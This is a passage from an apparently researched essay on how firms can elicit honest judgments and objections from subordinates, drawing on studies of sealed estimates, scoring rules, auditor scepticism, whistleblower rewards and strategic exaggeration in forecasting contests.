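Recording a first opinion also has a drawback, because people become attached to it. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues report in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* that people tend to stick to a poor first choice even without group pressure, because they judge new information by whether it supports that choice. Professionals also do this. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, both auditors and salespeople distorted new information to favor the option they were leaning toward, and making them accountable for their decisions did not reduce this among the auditors.

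Two established methods resemble the sealed procedure. In the nominal group technique, also called estimate-talk-estimate, people estimate privately, discuss their estimates, and then estimate privately again. The Delphi method replaces the discussion with anonymous written comments. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, compared the four methods in the title using 227 students in 44 groups, with 11 groups per method. The groups answered ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that the figure in 1900 was 4.1 percent.

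| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two questions and significantly less accurate on none, while nominal groups did better on one and worse on another. Earlier research mildly favours Delphi. Among studies of numerical estimates, Graefe and Armstrong count three in which Delphi beat unstructured discussion, one in which it lost and two in which they tied.

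These students had no supervisor in the room and mostly drew on the same general knowledge. A sealed estimate should help more when people have different information and a reason to defer, as Graefe and Armstrong expect, but their experiment can't show how much more.

### How far to revise

After seeing the supervisor's figure, the subordinate has to decide how far to move their own estimate toward it. If the two estimates are independent and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best combined estimate is an average that weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its typical error (the standard deviation).

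In the project example, the subordinate expects the work to take 100 days, with a typical error of 10. The supervisor expects 80 days, with a typical error of 20. Their precisions are 1/100 and 1/400, so the subordinate's estimate deserves four times as much weight:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96 days.

The combined estimate has a typical error of about 9 days, smaller than that of either estimate alone. If the errors follow a bell curve, the three probabilities of finishing within 90 days used in the procedure above are 16 percent by the subordinate's estimate, 69 percent by the supervisor's and 25 percent by the combined one.

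The right revision depends on how good the supervisor's estimates are:

| Supervisor's typical error | Weight on supervisor | Revised estimate | Chance of finishing within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 80% | 84 days | 91% |
| 10 days | 50% | 90 days | 50% |
| 20 days | 20% | 96 days | 25% |
| 40 days | 6% | 99 days | 18% |

If the subordinate and supervisor form their opinions independently, the subordinate should give some weight to both unless one is worthless. The firm can estimate each person's typical error from past forecasts, which is another reason to keep the supervisor's sealed figures.

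Often the opinions aren't independent, perhaps because both people relied on the same contractor's schedule. If s is the subordinate's typical error, t is the supervisor's and r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the supervisor's view is

(s² − r × s × t) / (s² + t² − 2 × r × s × t).

If the subordinate's typical error is 10 days and the supervisor's is 20, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors reduces the supervisor's weight from 20 to 12.5 percent, and the revised estimate is 97.5 days. At a correlation of 0.5 the weight is zero, so the subordinate is right to keep the original estimate of 100 days. At 0.75 the weight is −25 percent, and the best estimate is 105 days, which is further from the supervisor's estimate than the original was. The supervisor's lower figure is then mainly a sign that their shared error has pulled both estimates down.

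This last case is a legitimate reason to move away from the supervisor, but a contrarian could also use it as an excuse. Few subordinates could establish such a high correlation from a handful of past projects, so it makes sense for a firm to keep the weight from going below zero. If the two people are equally precise, their opinions get equal weight whatever the correlation, but a higher correlation makes the average less reliable. With typical errors of 10 days each, the average has a typical error of 7.1 days if the opinions are independent and 8.7 days if the correlation is 0.5.

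The written reasons help because they show which evidence the two people share. Minson and Mueller argue that discussion also gives people a common perspective, so an estimate from two people who worked together shouldn't count as two independent opinions. Two subordinates who confer before sealing their forecasts therefore provide less evidence than two independent forecasts would.

### What subordinates can still game

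Subordinates who know their supervisor well can often guess the figure the supervisor has sealed and adjust their reports toward it, as in Prendergast's yes-man model. Scoring reports against the outcome removes the direct reward for agreement, but the supervisor may still control subordinates' promotions.

Even an honest guess about the supervisor's view can distort the final estimate. Suppose the subordinate correctly guesses that the supervisor will say 80 days, gives the guess its proper weight and records 96 as a first estimate. The supervisor mistakes this for an independent opinion and takes a weighted average of it and 80, which counts the supervisor's view twice and gives 92.8 days instead of 96. To prevent this, the firm could give some questions to people who don't know whose project it is.

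Another trick is to start with an extreme forecast to look independent. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who wants to seem a fast learner and so exaggerates early information, but later becomes too reluctant to change course. The scoring rule discourages this only weakly. If the firm deducts $1,000 times the Brier penalty from a bonus, a subordinate who believes 16 percent but writes 2 percent loses about $20 on average. A supervisor's praise for bold first opinions could easily outweigh that loss.

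Refusing to revise can cost even less. In the project example, a subordinate who should move from 16 to 25 percent but doesn't will lose about $8 on average, while one who adopts the supervisor's 69 percent will lose about $194. Stubbornness costs a lot only when the supervisor knows much more than the subordinate. If the supervisor's typical error were 5 days, staying at 16 percent instead of moving to 91 percent would cost about $560.

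*Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li, 2007) explains why weaker advisers may be more stubborn. In the model, an adviser reports after a first clue and again after a better one. Being right both times helps the adviser's reputation most, so a mediocre adviser may repeat the first report and hope it is correct. A more able adviser whose information improves faster trusts the second clue more and follows it. In one example, a mediocre adviser's first clue is worthless and the second is right 90 percent of the time, yet when the two conflict, the adviser sticks to the first about half the time. A change of mind can therefore be a sign of ability when accuracy matters a great deal.

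The firm has to record an adviser's first forecast before the supervisor speaks. Li shows that if the firm asked for the first and second forecasts together at the end, advisers would give their latest opinion twice, to seem both consistent and accurate, and the first opinion would be lost.

The organization should also set the deadline for recording judgments, rather than let subordinates choose when to record them. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026), analysts choose when to make a prediction, and making one hurts their reputation in the short run while silence gradually improves it. Subordinates who could choose their timing would have a similar reason to wait, and the longer they waited, the more likely they would be to hear what the supervisor thinks.

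## Paying for objections that prove right

A firm that has recorded everyone's judgments can wait for the outcome and pay a bonus for each objection that proves right. How well this works depends mostly on how much people lose when their objections prove wrong.

### The penalty for a failed objection

Suppose the firm pays V for an objection that proves right, deducts C for one that proves wrong, and pays nothing for silence. A subordinate who thinks a decision has a probability p of being wrong can expect to gain

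pV − (1 − p)C

by objecting. This is positive when

p > C / (V + C).

If C is zero, the threshold is zero, so objecting is worthwhile whenever a decision has any chance of being wrong. If C equals V, the threshold is 50 percent.

Someone who hasn't studied the decisions knows at most the supervisor's error rate, e. Objecting to everything then brings in eV − (1 − e)C per decision on average, which is a loss only if

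C > V × e / (1 − e).

If a supervisor is wrong 20 percent of the time, the penalty for a mistaken objection has to exceed a quarter of the reward for a correct one. It has to exceed a ninth of the reward if the supervisor is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the whole reward if the supervisor is wrong half the time. A penalty just above these levels makes objecting worthwhile only for employees who think the supervisor is more likely to be wrong than the error rate alone suggests.

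The table applies this to the 100 decisions in the running example, with a reward of $100. The last column is for the subordinate who studies the decisions, objects to 22 of them and is right about 14.

| Penalty | Objecting pays above | Objects to everything | Studies the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | +$2,000 | +$1,400 |
| $25 | 20% | $0 | +$1,200 |
| $50 | 33% | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |
| $100 | 50% | −$6,000 | +$600 |
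| $200 | 67% | −$14,000 | −$200 |

With no penalty, a subordinate who does the work earns $600 less than one who doesn't. With a $200 penalty, the subordinate who does the work would do better to say nothing, because an objection that is 64 percent likely to be right falls below the threshold.

Studying has the largest advantage over objecting to everything or to nothing at the break-even penalty of $25, where it earns $1,200 and the other two earn zero. The advantage shrinks to $120 at a $10 penalty and $600 at a $100 penalty. This suggests a fairly small penalty, but the firm should set it somewhat above $25 in case it has underestimated the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor is wrong 30 percent of the time, a $25 penalty lets someone who objects to everything make $1,250 on 100 decisions. A $50 penalty prevents such profits for error rates up to one third.

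The firm also needs to judge outcomes accurately. The auditors in the earlier example recognise 90 percent of wrong decisions but also condemn 5 percent of right ones. They will uphold 22 percent of a blind objector's complaints, so the penalty has to exceed 28 percent of the reward instead of 25 percent. If they condemned 20 percent of right decisions, they would uphold 34 percent of the complaints, and the penalty would have to be more than half the reward.

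### When it is right to challenge everything

Sometimes a firm should want a low threshold for objecting. Suppose each objection leads to a check that costs $50,000 and always finds the mistake if there is one, and that a missed mistake costs $1 million. A check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5 percent. The decisions that the studious subordinate lets pass still have about an 8 percent chance of being wrong, so the firm should check those too. Checking all 100 decisions costs $5 million and prevents $20 million of losses, for a net gain of $15 million, compared with $12.9 million from checking only the 22 doubtful ones.

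If a check costs k and a missed mistake costs L, the firm can give subordinates the same incentives it has by setting the reward V and the penalty C in the ratio L − k to k, which makes the threshold for objecting k/L. In this example the penalty is one nineteenth of the reward, far below the one quarter needed to deter blind objections, so a subordinate who objects to everything makes money, and so does the firm.

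But in that case the firm can make the check routine and pay people to do it well, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to object. A reviewer who challenges every decision under such a rule isn't being contrarian, because they would do the same whoever made it. The argument also depends on the checks staying thorough, since the firm may do better with fewer checks if the checkers get bored and start to miss mistakes.

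### Luck in short records

The calculations so far concern averages, but a firm often has to judge someone on a handful of objections. If supervisors are wrong 20 percent of the time, about 12 percent of people who object indiscriminately will be right in at least 4 of their first 10 objections. That is at least twice the rate expected by chance, and a firm could easily mistake their luck for insight.

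Suppose a firm has 90 blind objectors and 10 people as good as the subordinate in the running example. After 10 objections each, about 11 of the blind objectors and nearly all of the good judges will have been right at least 4 times. So more than half of the people with this record have no insight. Requiring 7 correct objections out of 10 would exclude almost every blind objector, but also about half of the good judges.

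Longer records help a great deal. The chance that a blind objector is right at least 40 percent of the time falls from 12 percent over 10 objections to about 3 percent over 20 and 0.1 percent over 50. But a subordinate who makes 22 objections a year needs more than two years to reach 50, and by then the supervisor may have changed.

Luck also matters if the firm can't collect penalties. With a reward of $100 and a penalty of $50, a blind objector loses $200 on average over 10 objections but makes money if at least 4 succeed. If the firm pays the total as a year-end bonus that can't go below zero, objectors with a negative total owe nothing, and the average loss of $200 becomes an average gain of about $18. The firm would reduce this problem by paying a fixed fee for reviewing and deducting penalties from it.

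### Scoring against the supervisor

If both people have recorded probabilities, the firm can pay the subordinate according to a relative score, which is the subordinate's score minus the supervisor's on the same question. The Brier score is a penalty, so under it the relative score is the supervisor's penalty minus the subordinate's.

Say the supervisor reports s, while the subordinate believes q and reports r. Using the formula for the expected Brier penalty, the subordinate's expected gain is

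[(s − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (s − q)² − (r − q)².

The subordinate can't change the first term. The second is zero when r equals q, so the subordinate does best by reporting honestly, which earns the squared gap between the two beliefs.

For example, the supervisor gives a project an 80 percent chance of success and the subordinate believes it is 50 percent. The averages below use the subordinate's belief.

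| Subordinate's report | Gain if it succeeds | Gain if it fails | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (copies the supervisor) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (honest) | −0.21 | +0.39 | 0.09 |
| 0.35 | −0.38 | +0.52 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.96 | +0.64 | −0.16 |

Exaggerating to 20 percent doubles the apparent disagreement and reduces the expected gain to zero. Exaggerating further loses money on average. If the subordinate also believes 80 percent, reporting any other figure loses money on average.

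This is a two-person case of the market scoring rule, a method that Robin Hanson designed for combining many people's forecasts.

 

Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) describes a market in which anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. They receive the score of their own forecast and pay the score of the one they replaced. Repeating the current forecast earns nothing, and people maximize their expected profit by changing it to what they believe.

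The scheme doesn't become more expensive as more people join. If a third person changes the subordinate's 0.5 to 0.4, the subordinate's score cancels out of the total, and the firm pays only for the difference in score between the final forecast and the supervisor's. At $1,000 per point, with a supervisor's forecast of 0.8, the firm pays at most $640 on a question, however many people revise it.

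Hanson also cites markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts 6 times out of 8. This is encouraging, but if each comparison were a coin toss, the markets would still do at least this well about 14 percent of the time.

The firm has to choose the starting forecast carefully. If it treats each of the supervisor's decisions as a forecast of zero chance of error, a subordinate who says "20 percent chance of error" every time earns 0.04 per decision without studying anything. The subordinate in the running example would earn about 0.09, over 40 percent of it for knowing the base rate. If the firm starts from the base rate instead, repeating it earns nothing. Hanson notes that sponsors minimise their expected payments by starting from their own beliefs.

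Scoring forecasts against the base rate also rewards justified agreement. A subordinate who lowers the estimated chance of error from the base rate of 20 percent to 8 percent earns a little for the forecast. These small gains make up about a fifth of the subordinate's total, whereas a bonus for objections that prove right pays nothing for such forecasts.

A drawback of relative scoring is that the subordinate gains when the supervisor forecasts badly. In the project example, a subordinate who shares the decisive evidence beforehand may bring the supervisor's forecast down to 50 percent and lose the expected gain of 0.09. The firm could reward shared evidence separately, or score forecasts against a fixed base rate that the subordinate can't influence.

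Relative scoring does not remove luck either. Over 10 independent questions like this one, someone who reports 0.2 has about a 17 percent chance of outscoring someone who honestly reports 0.5. That matters little if the firm pays in proportion to the score, but more if only the top scorer wins a prize.

### How supervisors judge a failed objection

Many workplaces have no formal penalty for objections that prove wrong, but supervisors may still penalise them. Auditors, for example, have to follow up warning signs in a company's accounts even though most turn out to be innocent. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), supervisors evaluated staff who had shown the same appropriate scepticism, and gave lower ratings when the investigation found no misstatement. Staff who consulted their superiors during the investigation got better ratings,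 but the outcome still affected how they were rated. Auditors in the field expected to be judged this way.

An outcome can be legitimate evidence about someone's judgment. In the running example, a blind objector fails 80 percent of the time and the good judge 36 percent, so one failure should roughly halve the odds that an unknown objector is the good judge. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, report both outcome bias and its reverse. But Brazel and colleagues held the quality of the work constant, so there was much less reason to rate it lower for bad luck.

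In a follow-up with the same main title, *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the effect again in three studies. Recording in the budget file that the extra hours were due to justified scepticism didn't reduce it.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute the interpretation. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the effects of the sceptical action, its outcome and the budget overrun. Supervisors rewarded staff who found a misstatement but didn't penalise staff who found none, even those who went over budget. In the notation above, the disagreement is about whether C is positive or zero. If C is zero, supervisors aren't deterring scepticism, though auditors who expect a penalty may still hold back.

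### Rewarding scepticism that finds nothing

When mistakes are rare, a bonus for finding them may be too uncertain to motivate anyone. If 1 warning sign in 20 is serious and an auditor would need $50 to make up for the trouble of each investigation, the bonus has to exceed $1,000. A firm could instead reward every justified investigation, whatever it finds.

*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, tested this on 112 experienced auditors. In the scenario, they had questioned a client's accounting, annoyed the client, gone over budget and found nothing. Half read that their manager had rated this work "Exceeded Expectations", and the rest read that it had "Met Expectations". They then examined a company whose reported sales had risen by 9 percent while measures such as its number of customers had fallen by 1, 21 or 41 percent.

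Among auditors without the reward, 35 percent wanted more work when the warning sign was minor and 70 percent when it was severe. The rewarded auditors hardly responded to severity, and only 44 percent wanted more work in the severe case. They noticed the inconsistency, but only 53 percent of them planned to tell their manager, compared with 79 percent of the unrewarded auditors.

The researchers think the rewarded auditors saw their good rating as luck and decided to quit while they were ahead. The evidence is modest. Each group had only about 18 people, so the gap between 44 and 70 percent amounts to about five auditors. The reward also made no difference when all levels of severity were combined.

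Two further experiments suggest that consistent support for scepticism works better than a one-off reward. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) reports that a one-off reward again backfired among 36 professionals but made 52 accounting graduate students more likely to follow up warning signs. In a third experiment, with 71 students, the increase was larger when a supervisor consistently supported scepticism. Students haven't yet learned what audit firms usually reward, so it isn't clear how quickly experienced staff would come to trust a new policy.

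Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, found that consistent rewards made practising auditors more sceptical, but not when the software that flagged problems raised many false alarms. This is some reassurance that rewarding justified scepticism needn't make people object indiscriminately, but it also means that rewards can't make up for unreliable warnings.

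### Penalties that silence honest objectors

A penalty for failed objections can silence honest people along with blind objectors. *It Goes Without Saying* describes how auditors may avoid raising an issue if the extra work could look unnecessary in hindsight. In the table of penalties, a $200 penalty would silence the good judge.

Even a $100 penalty could silence someone who is 64 percent confident, if they feel losses twice as strongly as gains and so treat it as $200. An informal penalty has the same effect. If a failed objection already loses a subordinate the equivalent of $50 in a supervisor's goodwill, they must be 33 percent confident for objecting to be worthwhile, even without a formal penalty. Adding a formal penalty of $150 would raise that threshold to 67 percent. The firm should therefore estimate the informal penalty before adding its own.

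Changing how supervisors evaluate people may help. In the *A Matter of Perspective* experiment, supervisors who had to imagine themselves in the staff auditor's position gave higher ratings to appropriate scepticism that found nothing. They were as likely to rate it above expectations as scepticism that uncovered a misstatement. This exercise worked when the note in the budget file had not, but one experiment can't show that the effect would last through years of routine appraisals.

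Supervisors also respond to their own superiors. In a survey of 127 auditors for *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, those who expected their superiors to approve of a subordinate's justified but fruitless scepticism rated that scepticism more highly themselves, as did those who had worked in teams where people consulted one another. These are correlations, but they suggest that a firm can't fix the problem by instructing only its lowest level of managers.

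### Whistleblower awards

Whistleblower programmes pay, often very large sums, for accusations that prove right. Under the American False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Critics worry that such awards encourage meritless claims. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, noted that only 30 percent of the suits ended in a settlement, which seemed to support the critics.

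A low success rate doesn't show that higher awards attract worse claims, however. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested whether they do, using more than 5,000 suits filed from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court decisions increased financial incentives in some districts but not others. The affected districts received 6.9 percent more suits compared with the others. The Department of Justice investigated cases there 36.5 percent longer, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percent.

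If all the extra suits had been meritless, the settled share should have fallen from 30 percent to about 28. The result is therefore good evidence against the critics' strongest claim, but it isn't conclusive. A settlement doesn't prove an accusation, and the court decisions raised incentives partly by giving whistleblowers more power to negotiate settlements, which could have increased settlements even if the quality of the claims hadn't changed. Spagnolo and Nyreröd's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* also describes the wider evidence on reward programmes as rather encouraging.

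Whistleblowers already face a large informal penalty, which may explain why higher awards don't lead to many bad claims. In the suits that Dey and colleagues studied, employees reported no retaliation in only 21 percent of cases. Whistleblowers' annual income was later about $6,500 lower than that of similar colleagues, while their expected award was about $140,000.

Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is fairer, but Bigus and Momsen (2023) warn that it may also encourage claims without merit. By the threshold formula, every claim is worth making if a successful one is rewarded and there is no penalty for failing. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* presents a theoretical model in which larger awards must come with tougher sanctions for fraudulent reports, and courts must be accurate enough to tell those reports from genuine ones.

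Tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, are much cheaper to file than lawsuits. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) states that successful whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in cases worth over $1 million. The law firm Phillips & Cohen reports that the SEC received about 27,000 tips that year and made awards to 48 people.

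A few people can send a large share of the tips. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* reports that two individuals sent about 14,000 tips in 2024, up from about 7,000 the year before, while everyone else sent around 11,000 in both years. The increase in the total could look like a surge in whistleblowing, but it came from those two people.

The SEC can bar people who abuse the award process. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting* reports that the SEC has barred five people, one of whom had filed over 1,600 award applications unrelated to the cases they cited. The law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in making abuse look rare. A company could similarly withdraw the bonus from people who repeatedly file baseless objections, without fining anyone for an honest mistake.

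## When only the best forecasters win

A proper scoring rule keeps people honest if the firm pays them in proportion to their scores. Many contests instead give a prize to whoever has the best score, and firms do much the same when several people compete for one promotion. Forecasters then want to beat the others, and an honest forecast isn't always the best way to do that.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that organisers have practical reasons to prefer a single prize. One large sum is simpler to pay than many small ones, and it attracts more attention, as Netflix found when it offered $1 million for the best predictions of how users would rate films.

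### Two forecasters and one prize

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters. Suppose Ana thinks a project has an 80 percent chance of success and Ben thinks it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, Ben gets the better score if the project succeeds and Ana gets it if the project fails. Ana therefore thinks she has only a 20 percent chance of winning. If she reports 91 percent instead, she wins whenever the project succeeds, which she thinks is 80 percent likely.

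Exaggerating raises her expected Brier penalty by only (0.91 − 0.80)², or about 0.012. If the firm pays $1,000 per point and adds a prize for the better forecaster, she can expect to lose about $12 on her score, but her chance of winning the prize rises by 60 percentage points. Exaggerating is therefore worthwhile for any prize above about $20.

In *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analyse this kind of game between two forecasters, who each care partly about their score and partly about beating the other, and find that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward zero or one. In the example, Ben can answer Ana's 91 percent with 92 percent, and she can then go to 93. If they care only about the prize, they stop when both report 100 percent, because each then has an even chance of winning, and either one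 who lowered their forecast would win only if the project failed.

Ana and Ben look overconfident to an outsider because projects they call certain fail 10 or 20 percent of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision-maker who understands the exaggeration can correct for it. The correction works only if different beliefs lead to different reports. If everyone who believes 55 percent or more reports 100 percent, the supervisor can't tell a weak opinion from a strong one.

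Competition can also help uninformed forecasters. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) considers one forecaster who knows the true chance of an event and another who has no information. If the true chance is 70 percent, the uninformed forecaster wins 30 percent of the time by honestly reporting 50 percent. If they instead toss a coin to choose between reporting 0 and 100 percent, they win 40 percent of the time against an expert who reports 100 percent.

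When forecasters estimate a quantity, giving a slightly different answer from the others can improve the chance of winning. Suppose three people estimate a cost overrun that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the closest estimate wins. If all three give the honest average of 50, each wins a third of the time. If one says 49 instead, that person wins whenever the overrun is below 49.5 percent, or nearly half the time. A wild guess of 0 would win only a quarter of the time, so a small deviation works best here.

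### Contests with many forecasters

In a large contest, some forecasters will contradict a view they share with the others. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which everyone has the same information and only the most accurate forecaster wins. When there are enough forecasters relative to the number of questions, they all report either 0 or 100 percent.

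Suppose 100 people all believe a plan has an 80 percent chance of success. In equilibrium, about 80 of them report 100 percent and about 20 report 0 percent. Each of the 80 has an 80 percent chance of being in the winning group and then a 1 in 80 chance of the prize, or 1 percent overall. The other 20 have the same overall chance, because their group wins only 20 percent of the time but each member then has a 1 in 20 chance of the prize. Anyone who honestly reports 80 percent never wins, because someone else is always closer to the outcome.

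The 20 dissenters in this example have no evidence against the plan. They oppose it because fewer people are competing for the prize on that side. If the plan fails, one of them wins and may look perceptive, but Frongillo and colleagues point out that the winner is lucky rather than well calibrated. The supervisor learns nothing from any single forecast, though the share of forecasters on each side is close to the true probability.

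These results apply to large crowds that answer few questions. With one question and an 80 percent chance, ten forecasters are enough to guarantee such an equilibrium, but ten yes-or-no questions require at least 2,048 forecasters. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) similarly find that a winner-take-all contest makes forecasts of quantities "excessively differentiated".

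Exaggeration can make a crowd's average forecast more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues describe a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of strategic forecasts beats one of honest forecasts. One reason is that honest forecasters all use the same public information, so a simple average gives it too much weight. But more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average in practice, and they can make good use of honest reports.

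### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on geopolitical questions, ranked people by their total quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. The top 2 percent were named "superforecasters" and won a paid trip to a conference. Witkowski and colleagues treat it as well established that people who forecast well on past questions also tend to do well on later ones, which suggests that success in such tournaments isn't only luck.

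A cutoff like this still gives forecasters who expect to miss it a reason to take risks. Suppose a forecaster who reports honestly would score, on average, one standard deviation below the cutoff for the top 2 percent. That forecaster has a 16 percent chance of making it. If exaggerating lowers the average score by 0.2 standard deviations but increases the standard deviation by 50 percent, the chance rises to 21 percent. For someone whose honest score would average one standard deviation above the cutoff, the same exaggeration lowers the chance from 84 to 70 percent.

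The clearest real case comes from Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning contests, including an annual one to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he modelled each team's chance of winning and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, where the prizes were.

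Monroe and colleagues report that winners of real contests have repeatedly made their forecasts more extreme to improve their chances. This shows that people use the strategy and it can succeed, but not how common it is. Winners are also a biased sample, because people who exaggerated and lost rarely give interviews. Contest rules have changed little in response. Frongillo and colleagues note that competitions like Kaggle's still typically rank people by a proper scoring rule.

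### Do long contests keep people honest?

Monroe and colleagues show that when one forecaster is far ahead of the others, exaggeration can still help forecasters win, even in a contest with many questions. Many organisers assume that it stops helping once there are enough questions, because luck evens out.

Suppose a contest has 100 questions, and on each one an expert knows which answer has a 70 percent chance of being right. Her only rival knows nothing and always says 50 percent. If the expert honestly reports 70 percent, she wins if more than 60 of her favoured answers are right. If she reports 60 percent, halfway between her belief and the rival's, she wins if more than 55 are right. This raises her chance of winning from about 98 percent to 99.9 percent.

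Moving her forecasts toward her rival's lowers the expert's average score but also makes it less variable, which helps someone with a comfortable lead. Monroe and colleagues call this hedging, and they prove that in contests like this one, adding more questions never makes forecasters even approximately honest. The expert gains little by hedging, but the organiser hears 60 percent on every question when the expert knows the probability is 70 percent.

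The same paper finds conditions under which two forecasters will be approximately honest. They must be close in ability, uncertain about each other's forecasts, and facing questions that could move their scores either way. Roughly, this means each must have a 20 to 80 percent chance of winning. Within that range, a small improvement in score raises the chance of winning by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so trying to win is almost the same as trying to score well.

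While these conditions hold, adding questions slowly tightens the limit on how far a forecast can stray from the forecaster's belief. The limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions. But if one forecaster is even slightly better than the other, the better one will eventually be far ahead in a long contest, and the conditions will fail.

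Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return with three or more strong forecasters, because each has to beat the best of the others. They haven't proved this, but it fits what winners say. They also conjecture that, with enough questions, the best forecaster still usually wins even when the forecasts are distorted. If so, an ordinary contest may be a good way to find a forecaster to hire, even if it is a poor way to collect forecasts.

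### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues propose giving more accurate forecasters a better chance of the prize instead of giving it to the top scorer. They prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, so some changes to a forecast never affect who wins.

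Their lottery for a single question works like this:

1. Each forecaster records a probability.
2. When the outcome is known, the organiser gives each forecaster a score of 1 minus the Brier penalty, so that scores run from 0 to 1.
3. The organiser subtracts the average score of the rivals from each forecaster's own score.
4. With n forecasters, each one's chance of the prize is 1/n + (own score − rivals' average score)/n.
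5. The organiser draws a winner using these chances.

The third step comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which directly pays each forecaster the difference between their own score and their rivals' average. This rewards honesty for the same reason as the relative score against a supervisor, with the rivals' average replacing the supervisor's score. The differences add up to zero, so the chances of winning always add up to 1. Dividing each score by the total would also produce valid chances but would tempt people to shade their forecasts toward the less likely outcome.

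The table returns to Ana, who believes 80 percent, and assumes that Ben honestly reports 90.

| Ana's report | Chance of prize if project succeeds | Chance of prize if it fails | Average, by Ana's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 91% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 49.9% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% |

Honest reporting now gives Ana the best chance of winning, but only by a small margin. Reporting 91 percent instead lowers her chance of a $1,000 prize by 0.6 percentage points, which reduces her expected winnings by about $6. Wanting to impress a supervisor could easily outweigh that.

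The lottery also keeps cautious forecasters honest, which direct payment may not. With a single prize, everyone prefers a higher chance of winning, however they feel about risk.

However, the prize often goes to the worse forecaster. If the true chance of success is 80 percent, Ana is the better forecaster, yet she wins only 50.5 percent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one question, no other method in a broad class of honest methods does better. The top-score rule would do worse here, because if both reported honestly, Ana would win only when the project failed. In a larger field of n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among ten would win at most 20 percent of the time.

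The organiser can pick the best forecaster more reliably by holding a separate draw for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most draws. As the number of independent questions grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100 percent, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the subordinate in the running example, with an average penalty of 0.11, competes against a colleague who reports the base rate of 20 percent every time and averages 0.16. The subordinate wins each draw about 53 percent of the time. The subordinate's chance of winning overall is about 70 percent after 100 decisions and about 96 percent after 1,000. If both stayed honest, the subordinate would have the better total score about 99 percent of the time after only 100 decisions.

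This version also assumes that news about one question wouldn't change anyone's forecast on another. That may not hold in a firm, where projects often share a contractor or a budget. A firm that can pay everyone by score doesn't need the lottery. It makes most sense for an organiser who can offer only one prize and cares more about getting honest forecasts than about picking the best forecaster.

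### Rewarding people who are right when the majority is wrong

Another way to reward independence is to pay people only when they are right and most others are wrong. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) proposes such "minority rewards" and tests them in a simulation.

In their model, a yes-or-no outcome depends on many independent factors, some more important than others. Each person watches one factor and votes the way it points, and the group goes with the majority. People switch to factors that earn others more. Mann and Helbing compare three rewards:

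- a fixed payment for every correct vote;
- a fixed sum shared among everyone who votes correctly, as in a market;
- a payment for a correct vote only when fewer than half of the others are correct.

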